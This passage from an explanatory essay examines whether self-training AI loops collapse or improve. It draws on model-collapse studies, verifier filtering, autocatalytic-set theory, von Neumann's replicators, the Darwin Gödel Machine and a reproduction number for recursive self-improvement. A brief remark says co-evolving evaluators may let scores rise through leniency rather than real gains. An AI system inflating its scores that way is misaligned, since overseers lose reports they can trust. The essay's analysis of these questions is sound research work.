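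Performance got worse when models were trained with none of the original data. The reported loss, "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", could mean a rise from 20 to 28 or a rise of between 20 and 28 points. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Performance fell only slightly when a random 10% of the original data was mixed into every round. Those models also made ten passes over the data instead of five, so the retained data may not explain the whole difference.

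Even the first experiment didn't withdraw human text completely, because the models were continuing passages from the original articles. It is therefore a weaker test of a closed loop than it appears, though the models still got worse.

### Replacing data or keeping it

The theorems of Shumailov and colleagues assume that each generation trains only on data from the newest model. The published paper misprinted this assumption, and *Author Correction* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2025) fixed it. A developer who follows this procedure throws away the original data after the first round. There is little obvious reason to do this, because training doesn't use data up.

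In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared this replacement procedure with accumulation, where each generation's output is added to all the earlier data. They used TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of simple children's stories, and language models with 9 million to 125 million weights. They trained a new model from scratch for every generation.

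Models predicted real test stories less and less well when generated text replaced the earlier training data, but did as well as the first model or better when it was added to that data. This held for every model size and for two settings that controlled how randomly the models chose words. With replacement, errors rose faster at the less random setting, which favoured the most probable words, as we would expect if losing rare cases causes the decline.

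Accumulation also gives later models more data, so the researchers checked whether quantity alone explained the result. They let the dataset grow at the same rate but filled it entirely with the newest model's output. The models still got worse, but more slowly.

A simple mathematical model shows why. Suppose each generation fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data and then generates new data from that fit. If d is the number of input variables, σ² the variance of the noise and T the number of data points that each generation adds, the first model's expected error is

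c = σ²d / (T − d − 1).

Later errors depend on what happens to the old data:

| Training data for generation n | Expected error | At n = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Newest output only, fixed amount | c × n | 100c |
| Newest output only, growing amount | c × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) | about 5.2c |
| All data so far | c × (1 + 1/4 + … + 1/n²) | about 1.6c |

With replacement, every generation adds the full amount of new noise to the noise it inherits. With accumulation, the i-th batch makes up only 1/i of the data when it arrives, and because the error is squared, its noise adds only 1/i² as much to the error. The sum of these terms never exceeds π²/6, about 1.64, so the error stays bounded for any number of generations. The noise terms in the middle row also shrink, but their sum grows without limit.

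The two papers therefore agree on what happens when a developer replaces the data. They reach different conclusions about the future of AI because they assume different things about what developers do with old data.

In the mathematical model, accumulation prevents collapse, but the error never falls below c, the first model's error. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the experiment with a model that generates pictures of faces, errors still rose slowly under accumulation, and later models seemed to stop drawing details such as glasses.

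The "real" data in the language experiment, TinyStories, were written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are much stronger than the models in the loop. The data that stabilise a loop don't have to be human, as long as they come from outside the loop and stay fixed while the models change.

Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026), in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, looked for evidence of how developers choose training data in practice. Early documents for the Llama, GPT and Phi families show developers reusing old datasets and adding new material from the web. Vu and colleagues think the best description is "accumulate and subsample", meaning that developers keep all their data but train on a selection because computing power is limited. Documents published after 2023 generally don't describe the training data, so this is partly a guess about current models.

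New web text includes the output of many companies' models. Vu and colleagues cite an estimate that AI writes up to 40% of the content on popular sites such as Quora. They found, in theory and in experiments, that models can benefit from each other's output, which may contain concepts missing from their own training data. The models also become more alike. A rival's output can therefore serve as an outside input for a single company, but the industry as a whole is still training on its own output.

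### When the outside share shrinks towards zero

A loop that becomes more autonomous might use less outside data in each generation. Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*, analyses this case. Let P be the true distribution of the data, Q_t the distribution that the model has learned by generation t, and α_t the share of outside signal in the next round of training. The training data then follow the mixture

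α_t P + (1 − α_t) Q_t.

Zenil counts human text, feedback from an environment, and outputs approved by an external verifier as outside signal. A loop with a code executor, such as Absolute Zero, therefore receives outside signal even though people write none of its training tasks.

Suppose first that each model learns its mixture perfectly. The gap between the model and the truth then shrinks by a factor of 1 − α_t in each round, and we can work out what different supplies of outside signal would do:

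- With no outside signal, every model is an exact copy of the last, so the models get neither better nor worse.
- With a constant share of 10%, about 12% of the original gap is left after 20 rounds.
- With shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the gap after n rounds is 1/(n + 1) of its original size. It disappears in the long run, even though the outside share also falls to zero.
- With shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the outside signal runs out too fast, and more than half the gap remains however long the loop runs.

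Zenil argues that collapse follows whenever the share of outside signal tends to zero, so an AI that learns more and more from its own output can't reach a "singularity", a runaway increase in machine intelligence. The argument doesn't apply to loops that always keep at least some fixed share. But the third case above shows that a vanishing share doesn't cause collapse by itself, so the argument depends on the errors that real models make. Zenil describes two kinds of damage. If a model trains only on a finite sample of its predecessor's output, its expected diversity falls in every round, as in the bell-curve example. The model's average output can also drift away from the truth.

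Drift occurs only if sampling errors accumulate. Suppose each round adds an independent error of the same typical size to the model's average output. With no outside signal, the variance of the total error after 100 rounds is 100 times that of one round. With a constant outside share of 10%, the outside data pull the model back, and the variance levels off at about 5.3 times that of one round. If the outside share tends to zero while the errors stay the same size, the total error grows without limit, and Zenil's argument is strongest in this case.

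Accumulation avoids collapse because each new batch of errors has less effect than the last as the dataset grows. This happened in the experiments of Gerstgrasser and colleagues even though the original stories made up only 1/n of the data at generation n, so their share also tended to zero.

Another argument for inevitable decline, from information theory, is that a model that sees only samples from its predecessor can't learn anything about the world that its predecessor had lost. That is correct, but it doesn't rule out better use of the information the model already has. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) goes further and counts any change in a model's predictions caused by training on its own output as forgetting. This definition makes degradation inevitable, and the paper calls the explanation "tautological". The definition doesn't show that performance has to fall, because a change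 that raised the model's test scores would also count as forgetting.

### Selecting which outputs to keep

The loops described so far train on every item they generate. In practice, developers discard most of the bad items, and this selection can bring new information into the loop. Even a verifier that outputs only "yes" or "no" adds some information about the truth if its outputs depend on knowledge that the model lacks.

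Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied this with a model that generates handwritten digits. They trained it on 500 real images, then on its own output for 40 rounds. The digits degraded and lost their variety without a verifier, but with one they became sharp and looked about as good as those from a model trained on all 60,000 real images. The loop had no new real images to learn from, so the improvement must have come through the verifier.

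The paper also analyses a mathematical model with an imperfect verifier. The quantity to learn is θ*, and the verifier accepts data close enough to θ_c, its own estimate of θ*. Filtering reduces random error but pulls the trained model's estimate towards θ_c. Over many rounds, that estimate converges to θ_c whatever its starting point. A stricter verifier changes how fast the estimate converges, but not the value it converges to.

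Suppose the true value is 10 and the verifier's estimate is 10.5. A model that starts at 13 will improve until it reaches 10.5 and then stop, but one that starts at 10.1 will get worse because it was already closer to the true value than the verifier's estimate. Yi and colleagues therefore predict that early gains will level off and may reverse unless the verifier is perfect. They report that experiments with the digits and with a small language model that summarises news articles agree with the theory.

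Even a weak verifier can be useful at first. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) rates verifiers on a scale where random selection scores 0.5 and perfect selection scores 1. With random selection, a new model did worse than the model that generated its data, even with 10 million synthetic examples, 50 times as many as the generator had trained on. When a verifier selected the examples, the new model overtook the generator at a verifier score of about 0.6.

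Even when data is filtered, the amount used in each round affects performance. *Spend Wisely* (2025) found that when developers used the same amount of filtered data in every round, performance improved and then fell. Performance rose more smoothly when they increased the amount each round, though it sometimes still declined after very extensive fine-tuning.

*The Anti-Ouroboros Effect* (Adapala, 2025) makes the most optimistic claim about selection. Adapala had Gemma 2B, a Google model with about two billion weights, summarise scientific papers, and then fine-tuned it on its own summaries for five generations. He trained one version on every summary, another on a random selection, and a third on those that passed a quality filter. The random selection was a good control because it kept as many summaries as the filter did and differed only in which ones it kept.

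The score was ROUGE-L, which measures how much a summary overlaps with a reference summary. Adapala reports that it fell by 3.5% without a filter and 4.2% with the random filter, and rose by 6.6% with the quality filter. The falls are relative to the original model's score of 0.1746, but the rise is relative to 0.1638, the quality-filtered model's score after a dip in the first generation. That model's final score was 0.1746, the same as the original's. It improved slightly on the original in two other measures of quality, by 0.003 and 0.008 points. So the experiment is decent evidence that selection prevented a decline, but weak evidence that it produced an improvement.

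The filter also relied on outside information. It accepted summaries with a ROUGE-L score above 0.15, and computing that score requires a reference summary the model didn't write. It is also unclear how strict the filter was. Adapala describes a "small probability" that a summary below the threshold would get through, but the paper's formula for it, 1 minus the average score, gives about 83%.

A smaller experiment by Adapala shows the value of an outside reference more clearly. Adapala had a simple digit-recognition program learn from its own labels for ten rounds, and its accuracy fell from 90% to 57%. When it could look up correct labels in the original training set, its final accuracy was about 95%. Keeping four versions of the program and breeding from the best two didn't help, and accuracy ended at 54%.

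### When a model can judge its own work

Without an outside verifier, the model has to judge its own answers, as in Self-Rewarding Language Models. Whether this helps depends on the difference between how well the model generates answers and how well it recognises good ones.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define this difference precisely. Let J(f) be the average quality of the answers that model f writes, for example the share that are correct. Now let a model g score those answers, and give the high-scoring ones more weight or discard the rest. The generation-verification gap is the resulting gain in average quality:

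gap(f, g) = J(f after filtering by g) − J(f).

In self-improvement, f and g are the same model. If fine-tuning reproduces the filtered answers with a small loss of quality, the next model is better by at least the gap minus that loss.

The gain comes from rejecting wrong answers, and it runs out when the only wrong answers left are ones the model accepts. Suppose a model answers the same question 100 times and gets 40 answers right. When it grades them, it accepts all 40. It rejects 42 of the wrong answers, perhaps because it notices a slip in the arithmetic, but accepts the other 18 because they rest on a misunderstanding it still has when grading. Of the 58 accepted answers, 69% are correct, compared with 40% of the original 100, so the gap is 29 percentage points.

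If training reproduces this mixture, the next model will be right 69% of the time. All its wrong answers will now contain the misunderstanding, and the judge will accept them, so the gap is zero and further rounds of training only repeat the error. Accuracy can rise above 69% only with a judge that can detect the misunderstanding.

Filtering a model's answers by its own scores generally helps when the model tends to score correct answers to a question higher than incorrect ones. It can do this because checking an answer can use knowledge that writing it did not. For example, a model may write down a wrong solution to an equation and then find the mistake by substituting it back in. Filtering leaves average accuracy unchanged if the scores are unrelated to correctness, and lowers it if the model scores its confident mistakes highest. The answers must also vary, because filtering can't improve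 a set of answers that are all wrong in the same way.

Song and colleagues measured the gap for models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families on mathematics problems, with 128 answers to each problem. With nearly every grading method, small models such as the half-billion-weight Qwen models and Llama-2 7B had no positive gap, although they solved some of the problems. With some methods, the gap as a share of the room for improvement was greater for larger models and rose steadily with the computing used in pretraining. When one model graded another's answers, the gap increased if the grading model was stronger and decreased if the answering model was stronger.

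Repeating the process gave little further benefit. The gap fell to about zero within a handful of rounds, at a rate that didn't depend on model size, and the answers became less diverse. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* describes similar findings for models that revise their own text, where the gains usually stop after a few iterations and a faulty reflection can strengthen a false belief.

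Most models also failed to improve themselves on questions that required retrieving facts. We would expect this, because recalling the date of a battle and recognising the correct date draw on the same memory, so a model that never learned the date has nothing to check its answer against.

These models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones are probably better judges. That would make the first gains larger but wouldn't remove the ceiling, since even an excellent judge stops helping once the only errors left are ones it can't detect.

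### Fresh text or an independent check?

For a loop that already has a capable model and has kept its original data, an independent check matters more than fresh text. Stored text was enough to prevent collapse in the experiments by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, and a developer can keep it indefinitely. But stored text alone mostly keeps later models from becoming worse than the first. The digit experiment shows that a good verifier can produce a large improvement without new text.

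A model still needs fresh text or some other contact with the world to learn about anything that has changed since it was trained. It can't learn who won last week's election from a proof checker, for example. In domains without a reliable check, human writing and ratings remain the main way to correct errors that a model can't recognise.

If a developer stops collecting text, the loop can keep improving in mathematics and programming while the model's knowledge of current events goes out of date. If the developer also removes the proof checkers, tests and human ratings, the loop has to rely on the model's own judgement, and improvement should stop after a few rounds. If the developer then deletes the stored data and stops filtering, the models should start to collapse. If the first model and a supply of prompts were in the food set, the RAF algorithm would return the same result in all these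 cases, because each generation would still produce a model.

The experiments are much smaller than frontier training runs. Shumailov and colleagues used a model with 125 million weights, Gerstgrasser and colleagues used none larger than that, and Adapala used one with about two billion. Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 32,000 times as many as TinyStories contains. With samples that large, common words and widely known facts are unlikely to disappear by chance. Rare facts, minority languages and unusual styles would probably disappear first, and their loss could easily go unnoticed in an average test score.

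The small studies are therefore better evidence about mechanisms than about rates. Finite sampling loses rare cases at any scale, and a model can't correct an error that neither it nor its verifier can detect. But we can't assume that a frontier model would collapse after the same number of generations as a model with 125 million weights, especially if the frontier model's developer keeps old data and filters new data. Yi and colleagues cite work in which even a small proportion of synthetic data harmed performance, so keeping the synthetic share low may not fully protect a model.

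The problem of a biased verifier has already appeared at a larger scale. In A-Evolve-Training's run with a 30-billion-weight model, the internal measure of progress stopped tracking the external target.

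## Can a self-producing set make something better than itself?

A self-producing set can make something better than itself, but catalytic closure does not guarantee it. In simulations, chemical sets respond to natural selection only if they contain loops that can appear and disappear separately. Some AI systems have already produced better versions of part of themselves, and people supplied the test that defined "better".

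A chemical set keeps making the same types of molecule, so the RAF definition doesn't cover improvement. A training loop makes a different model each time. This difference is hidden in the worked network because every model is labelled M, and the network's loop depends on that shared label.

### A separate type for each generation

Suppose we count each model as its own type. M₁ helps to make M₂, M₂ helps to make M₃, and so on. To keep the network small, we can treat the whole development of a model as one reaction that uses human text (T) and computing (K):

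| Reaction | Catalyst |
|---|---|
| T + K → M₂ | M₁ |
| T + K → M₃ | M₂ |
| T + K → M₄ | M₃ |

If somebody supplies M₁, we can list it as food. Every reaction then has its inputs, and the reactions can run in order with each catalyst already present, so the chain is a CAF set. But each model only catalyzes the production of the next, so no model contributes to its own production, even indirectly. The chain isn't stoichiometrically autocatalytic either, because a loop would have to lead back to M₁, which no reaction makes.

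If nobody supplies M₁, the RAF algorithm removes every reaction. All the inputs are food, so the closure at first contains M₂, M₃ and M₄. The reaction that makes M₂ has no catalyst, so the algorithm deletes it, and the closure no longer contains M₂. This leaves the reaction that makes M₃ without a catalyst, so the algorithm deletes that too, and it deletes the reaction that makes M₄ in the next pass.

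More links between the generations would not help, even if M₄ could be made with help from either M₂ or M₃. In any set of such reactions, the one that makes the oldest model needs a still older model as its catalyst, and nothing in the set makes that older model. Unless the catalyst is food, the set is not collectively autocatalytic.

A chain that never ends fails for the same reason, although endless chains can pass in other cases. Steel extended the theory to open-ended systems, where there is no limit on how many types can form, and gave this example with a single food item, f:

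f → x₁, f + x₁ → x₂, f + x₂ → x₃, and so on for ever.

The catalyst of each reaction is the *next* product in the chain, so x₂ speeds up the reaction that makes x₁, and x₃ speeds up the reaction that makes x₂. The whole infinite chain is a RAF set. If we cut it off at any length, the last reaction has no catalyst and must be removed. The reaction before it then loses its catalyst too, and so on until no reactions are left. The chain therefore contains no finite RAF set and no CAF set.

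Steel's chain passes because later products catalyse the formation of earlier ones. This works in a vessel, where x₁ is still forming after x₂ has appeared, but the newest product must still form without a catalyst the first time. A comparable AI company would build each new model by human effort alone and use it only to remake older models more cheaply. In the self-training loop, earlier models help make later ones, so even infinitely many generations do not close the loop.

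### When many models count as one type

A loop appears only if we group the generations into one type, "model", so that the reaction makes a model with a model as its catalyst. The definition lets whoever builds the network choose the types, and a careless choice can create a spurious loop. For example, a mill uses looms to make cloth. If we classed looms and cloth together as "manufactured goods", the mill would use manufactured goods to make manufactured goods, and it would pass the test even though cloth can't weave.

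Chemistry suggests a stricter rule, since any molecule of a given type can do the job of any other. By the same standard, models belong to one type only if each could do that type's job in the network. They need not be identical, just as two bacteria with slightly different genes can both digest glucose and divide.

Hintze's tiny self-replicating models easily meet this standard, because a child that copies the genome exactly can do everything its parent did. At the leading companies, a new model can usually do its predecessor's work, but the predecessor often can't do the new model's. For example, Claude now writes most of the code that Anthropic merges, and a model from 2024 probably couldn't replace it.

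A better model can still count as the same type if we define the type by a minimum ability. Let M mean "any model that can do its share of the work well enough to produce another model that can do the same". Early models fall outside this type, so people have to make the first member. After that, the loop continues as long as each new model meets the minimum. It would break if the models got worse, as they do in some experiments without outside checks.

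How many real models qualify depends on what "its share of the work" includes. Recent models at the leading companies plausibly qualify if people set the aims and review the code, but the evidence suggests that no leading model qualifies yet if models have to do all the work themselves.

Grouping the models into one type, M, creates a loop but hides whether they improve. The reaction that makes M from M looks the same whether the second model is better than the first, equally good or slightly worse. A network that treats each model as a separate type can record that M₃ is better than M₂, but it has no loop. To find out whether a self-producing set can improve, we need to look at how its members vary and which variants survive.

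### Can autocatalytic sets evolve?

Kauffman thought that self-producing sets could make something better than themselves. He argued that some sets would reproduce faster than others and so have higher fitness, and therefore "we have evolution without a genome". The network itself would evolve. A research synthesis from the John Templeton Foundation (2022) describes autocatalytic sets as wholes that can evolve, made of molecules that generally can't evolve on their own.

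The biologist John Maynard Smith listed three requirements for natural selection: things must multiply, they must differ in ways that affect how well they survive or multiply, and their offspring must resemble them. Autocatalytic sets clearly multiply, but whether they meet the other two requirements is disputed.

In *Lack of evolvability in self-sustaining autocatalytic networks constraints metabolism-first scenarios*, Vasas, Szathmáry and Santos (2010) tested a model in which fatty molecules gather into droplets. Each molecule influences which others join, and a droplet splits when it gets big enough. A droplet has no genes, so its offspring can inherit only its composition. In simulations, droplets passed on their composition too inaccurately for selection to preserve the fitter droplets. Whatever the researchers selected for, the population drifted back to the mixture that the model's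 equations favoured.

Kauffman then joined some of his critics for a second study. Vasas, Fernando and colleagues (2012), in *Evolution before genes*, simulated his original chemistry, where short chains of building blocks join, split and catalyse one another's reactions. They placed each network in a compartment that took in food, grew and divided, with its molecules shared out at random between the two halves. They then tried three versions of the chemistry:

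- In the original version, every compartment settled into the same composition. With no lasting differences, selection had nothing to work on.
- In the second version, some molecules destroyed others. Compartments could now settle into several compositions, but selection could not reliably favour any of them. The population typically settled into one or fluctuated between them, because the effects of growth and division overrode selection.
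- In the third version, rare uncatalysed reactions produced new molecules. Occasionally one of these started a new loop that sustained itself, and selection could act on whether a compartment had that loop.

A system with several stable states can evolve only if selection can make the fitter states more common. The second version contradicts the common assumption that having several stable states is enough.

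The third version worked because of what the paper calls an autocatalytic core, a group of molecules that all help to produce one another. Any one of them can restart the whole core. A periphery of other molecules depends on the core. Vasas and colleagues compare the core to a set of genes and the periphery to the body those genes produce. A compartment gains a core through a lucky reaction. When the compartment divides, a half that receives none of the core's molecules loses the core.

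Only 5 of 460 runs gained a lasting new core. The researchers used one of these networks to simulate natural selection among 100 compartments. Compartments with the new core grew faster and became the majority. When the researchers gave compartments without the core an extra advantage of 1%, those became the most common instead.

This reversal shows that selection worked, and that it favours whichever networks multiply faster under the current conditions, whether or not they are more complex or more capable. In an AI company, people set those conditions when they decide which models to keep, copy and build on.

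A core also carries only one bit of heritable information, because a compartment either has it or lacks it. Twenty independent cores would allow about a million combinations, but an RNA molecule with only 100 bases can store 200 bits, as many as 200 cores. Vasas and colleagues therefore doubt that such sets could keep evolving indefinitely, and suggest that they might have prepared the way for RNA.

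### How common are separate cores?

The RAF theorists accepted the new conditions but argued that many networks would meet them. Hordijk, Steel and Kauffman had found in 2012 that a large RAF set usually contains many smaller ones, whose number can grow exponentially with network size. In *Conditions for Evolvability of Autocatalytic Sets* (2014), Hordijk and Steel treated irreducible RAFs as roughly equivalent to cores and built an example small enough to follow by hand.

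The food consists of two building blocks, 0 and 1, and longer molecules form by adding one block at a time. The molecule 000 catalyses the two reactions that lead to it (0 + 0 → 00 and 00 + 0 → 000), and 111 does the same for the two that lead to 111. Each pair is an irreducible RAF that can start only after its catalyst has formed by chance without catalysis. After a short time, simulations with identical starting conditions could therefore have neither pair running, only the first, only the second, or both.

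If the simulation runs for longer, both pairs always appear, because they use different food and don't compete, so the variation was only temporary. To get lasting variation, Hordijk and Steel added catalysts for a third set, which makes the alternating molecules 010 and 101 and needs both kinds of food. Now either both pairs run together or the third set runs alone, because whichever gets established first uses up the food too quickly for the other to start.

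They then sampled irreducible RAFs from a random network whose maxRAF had 288 reactions. One sample of 500 contained no repeats, and further samples almost never contained any. From this they estimated that the network had at least 25,000 irreducible RAFs. If there were exactly 25,000, all equally likely to be sampled, a sample of 500 would have less than a 1% chance of containing no repeats, so the true number is probably higher.

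Hordijk and Steel conclude that evolvability may be an expected property of autocatalytic sets. The abundance of irreducible RAFs is good evidence that the raw material for variation is common, but weaker evidence that the variation lasts. The sampled sets were far from independent, since pairs of them shared about a third of their reactions on average. The simulations of this network also ran for only two units of time, and in the first small example, differences seen over a short time later disappeared.

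*Impact of composition on the dynamics of autocatalytic sets* (Ravoni, 2020) notes that a simple RAF set left to itself tends to end up running every reaction in the maxRAF, which leaves no room for selection. In the paper's simulations, connecting two sets could change this, particularly if the connection involved their starting materials. *Long-term behaviours of Autocatalytic sets* (Ravoni, 2020) makes the general point that satisfying the RAF conditions is not enough to determine how a network behaves over time or to make it evolvable.

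Golnik and colleagues link evolvability to the difference between RAF and CAF sets, pointing out that sets can evolve to some extent because some catalysts appear only later. A CAF set can start whenever its food is present, so two compartments with the same food will both end up with it. A set that needs a chance event to start can be present in one compartment and absent from another, and their offspring can inherit this difference.

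An AI developer can easily arrange variation and inheritance without this kind of luck, by training many variants of a model and copying the best one exactly. Selection is harder. A model doesn't multiply by being good at something, so a person or a program has to measure the variants and choose which to copy.

### Von Neumann's threshold

The mathematician John von Neumann considered this question for machines in the late 1940s. A machine tool makes parts simpler than itself, whereas living things have offspring as complex as they are, and their descendants can become more complex over many generations. He proposed that machines have a "critical size". Machines below it can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build machines as complex as themselves or more so, in a process that "can become explosive".

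He also described a machine that would be above the threshold. It floats among a practically unlimited supply of parts and carries a blueprint of itself on a tape. It has a constructor that can build anything a blueprint describes, a copier that duplicates a tape without interpreting it, and a controller. It reproduces in three steps:

1. The controller makes the copier duplicate the blueprint.
2. The constructor reads one copy and builds a new machine from the surrounding parts.
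3. The controller attaches the other copy to the new machine and releases it.

The machine uses the blueprint in two ways, as instructions to follow and as an object to copy. Copying the blueprint avoids an endless regress, because the blueprint doesn't have to contain a description of itself. Biologists later found that cells use DNA in the same two ways, reading it to make proteins and copying it for their offspring.

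Suppose the machine also has an extra part that plays no role in reproduction. If a random error changes the description of that part, the offspring will have the altered part and pass it on. Some alterations will be improvements. An error in the description of the constructor, copier or controller will usually leave the offspring unable to reproduce. A machine that can copy itself exactly can therefore have offspring better than itself, provided some errors are harmless.

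A system can copy itself without being able to improve. In *Does self-replication imply evolvability?*, LaBar, Adami and Hintze observe that people often assume self-replicators can evolve, although computer viruses copy themselves and don't appear to. The self-replicating language models described earlier have the same limitation, because every copying error broke the program and left no surviving variants for selection to act on.

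Those experiments also show roughly where current models stand relative to von Neumann's threshold. The models that wrote working genomes were vastly larger than the offspring those genomes build, and the Qwen model's child was much less capable than its parent. Von Neumann would have called both cases degenerative. But these results reflect one researcher's budget, and companies with far more computing and human help routinely produce models better than their predecessors.

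Von Neumann never defined complexity precisely, but he described it as "the potentiality to do things". For AI models, the minimum ability we used to group generations into one type is a more practical version of his threshold. A model is above this threshold if it can produce another model at least as good at producing models.

### Does a model have to understand itself?

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (July 2026) proposes a different version of the threshold for AI. It argues that a system can keep improving itself without human help only if it can introspect, which means running a simulation of its own code, evaluating the result and modifying the code accordingly. Introspection in this sense doesn't imply consciousness.

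Kleene's second recursion theorem, a classic result in computer science, guarantees that there are programs that can work on their own code. The paper builds one in the style of von Neumann's machine, with a working part and a description of that part. It then argues that a finite, self-contained program must contain a description of its whole working part, and a way to read that description, if it can deliberately change any part of itself.

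By this standard, the paper finds only "quasi-introspection" in today's language models. They have some knowledge of what they can and can't do, but the evidence is mixed on whether they have special access to their own workings. One study found that a model predicted its own behaviour better than another model trained on examples of that behaviour. A second study, of 21 models, found no such advantage. A language model also can't read its own weights, which contain far more data than it can take in at once.

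The proofs concern what a program can reach, not what makes it better. One step in the argument uses a program that replaces part of itself with every possible string of symbols in turn, shortest first, and accepts every change. This program eventually reaches every variant of that part, including excellent ones, but it never stops at them because it has no test for quality. The paper also proves that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary change is an improvement. It avoids this problem by evaluating only what a program does within a fixed number of steps.

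The paper calls its threshold for language models a conjecture and says that crossing it wouldn't guarantee better performance. There is also good reason to doubt that introspection is always needed. Bacteria have become resistant to antibiotics without any model of how their own cells work, because they varied and the antibiotics killed those that lacked resistance. A system that can try many changes and discard the failures doesn't have to predict which will succeed. Introspection matters most where trials are expensive, as when each one requires training a large model, or where there is no outside test.

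### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, is an AI system built around trial and selection. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are almost never available in practice, so the Darwin version tests its changes instead.

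What evolves is a coding agent, a program that lets a language model read files, edit them and run commands. The system keeps an archive of agents, which at first contains only one, and repeats a cycle:

1. It picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few existing offspring.
2. The parent examines records of its past failures, proposes a change to its own code and makes the change.
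3. The resulting child attempts a set of programming tasks.
4. If the child still works and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if its score is lower than its parent's.

The last step matters because a change that hurts at first may allow a later improvement. Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a test based on real software faults, rose from 20% to 50%. In a separate experiment on Polyglot, which tests several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better tools for viewing and editing files, and had learned to produce several solutions and choose among them. Versions of the system without the archive, or without agents that modified themselves, did worse.

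The agents evolve by Maynard Smith's criteria, because they multiply, vary, and inherit their parents' code. They can inherit a far wider range of changes than a chemical core can, since a change can be any piece of program text. Agents that are better at programming can also be better at producing new agents, because modifying an agent is a programming task.

But most of what determined the agents' ability stayed fixed. The language model inside them did not change, so the system improved how the agents used the model's existing skills without training it in new ones. The programming tests that defined "better" and the procedure for choosing parents and maintaining the archive also came from outside. In RAF terms, the language model was food that catalysed every step, and no agent could have made another without it.

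*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* describes a similar limit in the Gödel Agent, which also rewrites the code around a language model but not the model itself. The paper calls this kind of self-modification partial. A-Evolve-Training did change a model's weights over its four rounds, but people chose its objective.

A fixed test also limits what selection can achieve, since an agent gains nothing from abilities that the test doesn't measure. The SWE-bench tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, where OpenAI later found many faulty problems, so selection may sometimes have favoured the wrong changes.

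Two successors change how the system selects agents. The Huxley Gödel Machine estimates how well an agent's whole line of descendants will do, because the agent with the highest score may not have the best offspring. The Red Queen Gödel Machine (2026) goes further and lets the evaluators evolve with the agents, dividing the process into limited periods so that the target doesn't shift too erratically. Evolving the evaluators removes the ceiling that a single fixed test imposes, but scores may then rise only because the evaluators have become more lenient. To find out whether the last agents are better than the first, someone still has to give both the same test.

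## When does the loop amplify its own gains?

The loop amplifies its own gains if an improvement in one development cycle causes a larger improvement in the next. A loop can have catalytic closure without doing this, because even very weak catalysts can satisfy the RAF definition. The most detailed public estimate, from September 2026, is that the loop has a little over half the strength it would need to amplify its gains. In November METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. But a loop at half the required strength could produce that speed-up, so the finding doesn't show that the loop has reached the required strength.

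### Why a catalytic cycle is not enough

The RAF definition ignores speed, so a model counts as a catalyst whether it makes coding 1% faster or a hundred times faster. Steel and Hordijk (2018), in *Tractable Models of Self-Sustaining Autocatalytic Networks*, added speed by giving each pairing of a catalyst and a reaction its own rate. They scored a RAF set by the rate of its slowest reaction when every reaction has its fastest available catalyst. By this measure, faster coding would not speed up an AI pipeline if human review were the slowest step.

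We also need to know whether the network as a whole grows. Jain and Krishna, in *Graph Theory and the Evolution of Autocatalytic Networks*, work this out from a matrix with a row and a column for each type of molecule. An entry is 1 if the column's molecule catalyses the formation of the row's molecule, and 0 if it doesn't. They assume that reactants are plentiful, so each molecule forms at a rate equal to the total amount of its catalysts. The growth rate that the network settles into is then the matrix's largest eigenvalue. Three small networks show how this works:

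- In a chain, the first molecule catalyses the second and the second catalyses the third. The eigenvalue is 0. The second molecule grows in proportion to time and the third in proportion to time squared, but nothing grows exponentially.
- Two molecules that catalyse each other have an eigenvalue of 1, and both grow exponentially.
- If one molecule exchanges catalysis with two others, the eigenvalue is √2, about 1.41. This network grows faster because more routes lead back to each molecule.

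Jain and Krishna show that the eigenvalue is always 0 without a cycle and at least 1 with one. So it might seem that every catalytic cycle must grow strongly, but the result depends on every entry being 0 or 1. Real catalysts differ in strength, and real molecules break down or wash away. The equation they start from allows for both:

growth of molecule i = Σⱼ kᵢⱼyⱼ − φyᵢ

Here yᵢ is the amount of molecule i, kᵢⱼ is how strongly molecule j catalyses its formation, and φ is the rate of loss. Suppose two molecules catalyse each other with strengths of 0.9 and 0.4. The eigenvalue is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. The amounts grow only if the eigenvalue is greater than φ, so with a loss rate of 1 both amounts shrink toward zero. The pair still forms a catalytic cycle and can still be a RAF set, but the molecules disappear faster than they form.

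### A reproduction number for AI research

AI research has its own kind of loss, because discoveries get harder to make once the easy ones have gone. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, compares this growing difficulty with the help that better models give to research. He measures capability by how far the cost of a fixed set of research tasks has fallen, on a logarithmic scale where a gain of 0.01 makes the tasks about 1% cheaper. His model has three main quantities:

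- The recursive gain, a, is the proportional rise in research productivity for each unit of capability, if nothing gets in the way.
- The fraction χ (chi) is the part of that rise that survives evaluation, training and deployment and so helps to produce the next model.
- The hardening rate, σ (sigma), is the proportional fall in research productivity for each unit of capability, because the remaining problems are harder.

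Suppose a laboratory makes an extra gain of 0.01. It has used up some of the easier discoveries, which lowers its pace of research by σ × 0.01. Its better model raises the pace by χa × 0.01. If χa is greater than σ, the laboratory moves further and further ahead of where it would otherwise have been. If χa is smaller, the lead fades. The ratio of the two is the reproduction number:

R = χa / σ

(R is a number here and no longer a set of reactions.) Some illustrative values show how it can change:

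| a | χ | σ | R | Effect of a 0.01 gain on the pace of research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | +1.5% − 2% = −0.5% |
| 3 | 0.8 | 2 | 1.2 | +2.4% − 2% = +0.4% |
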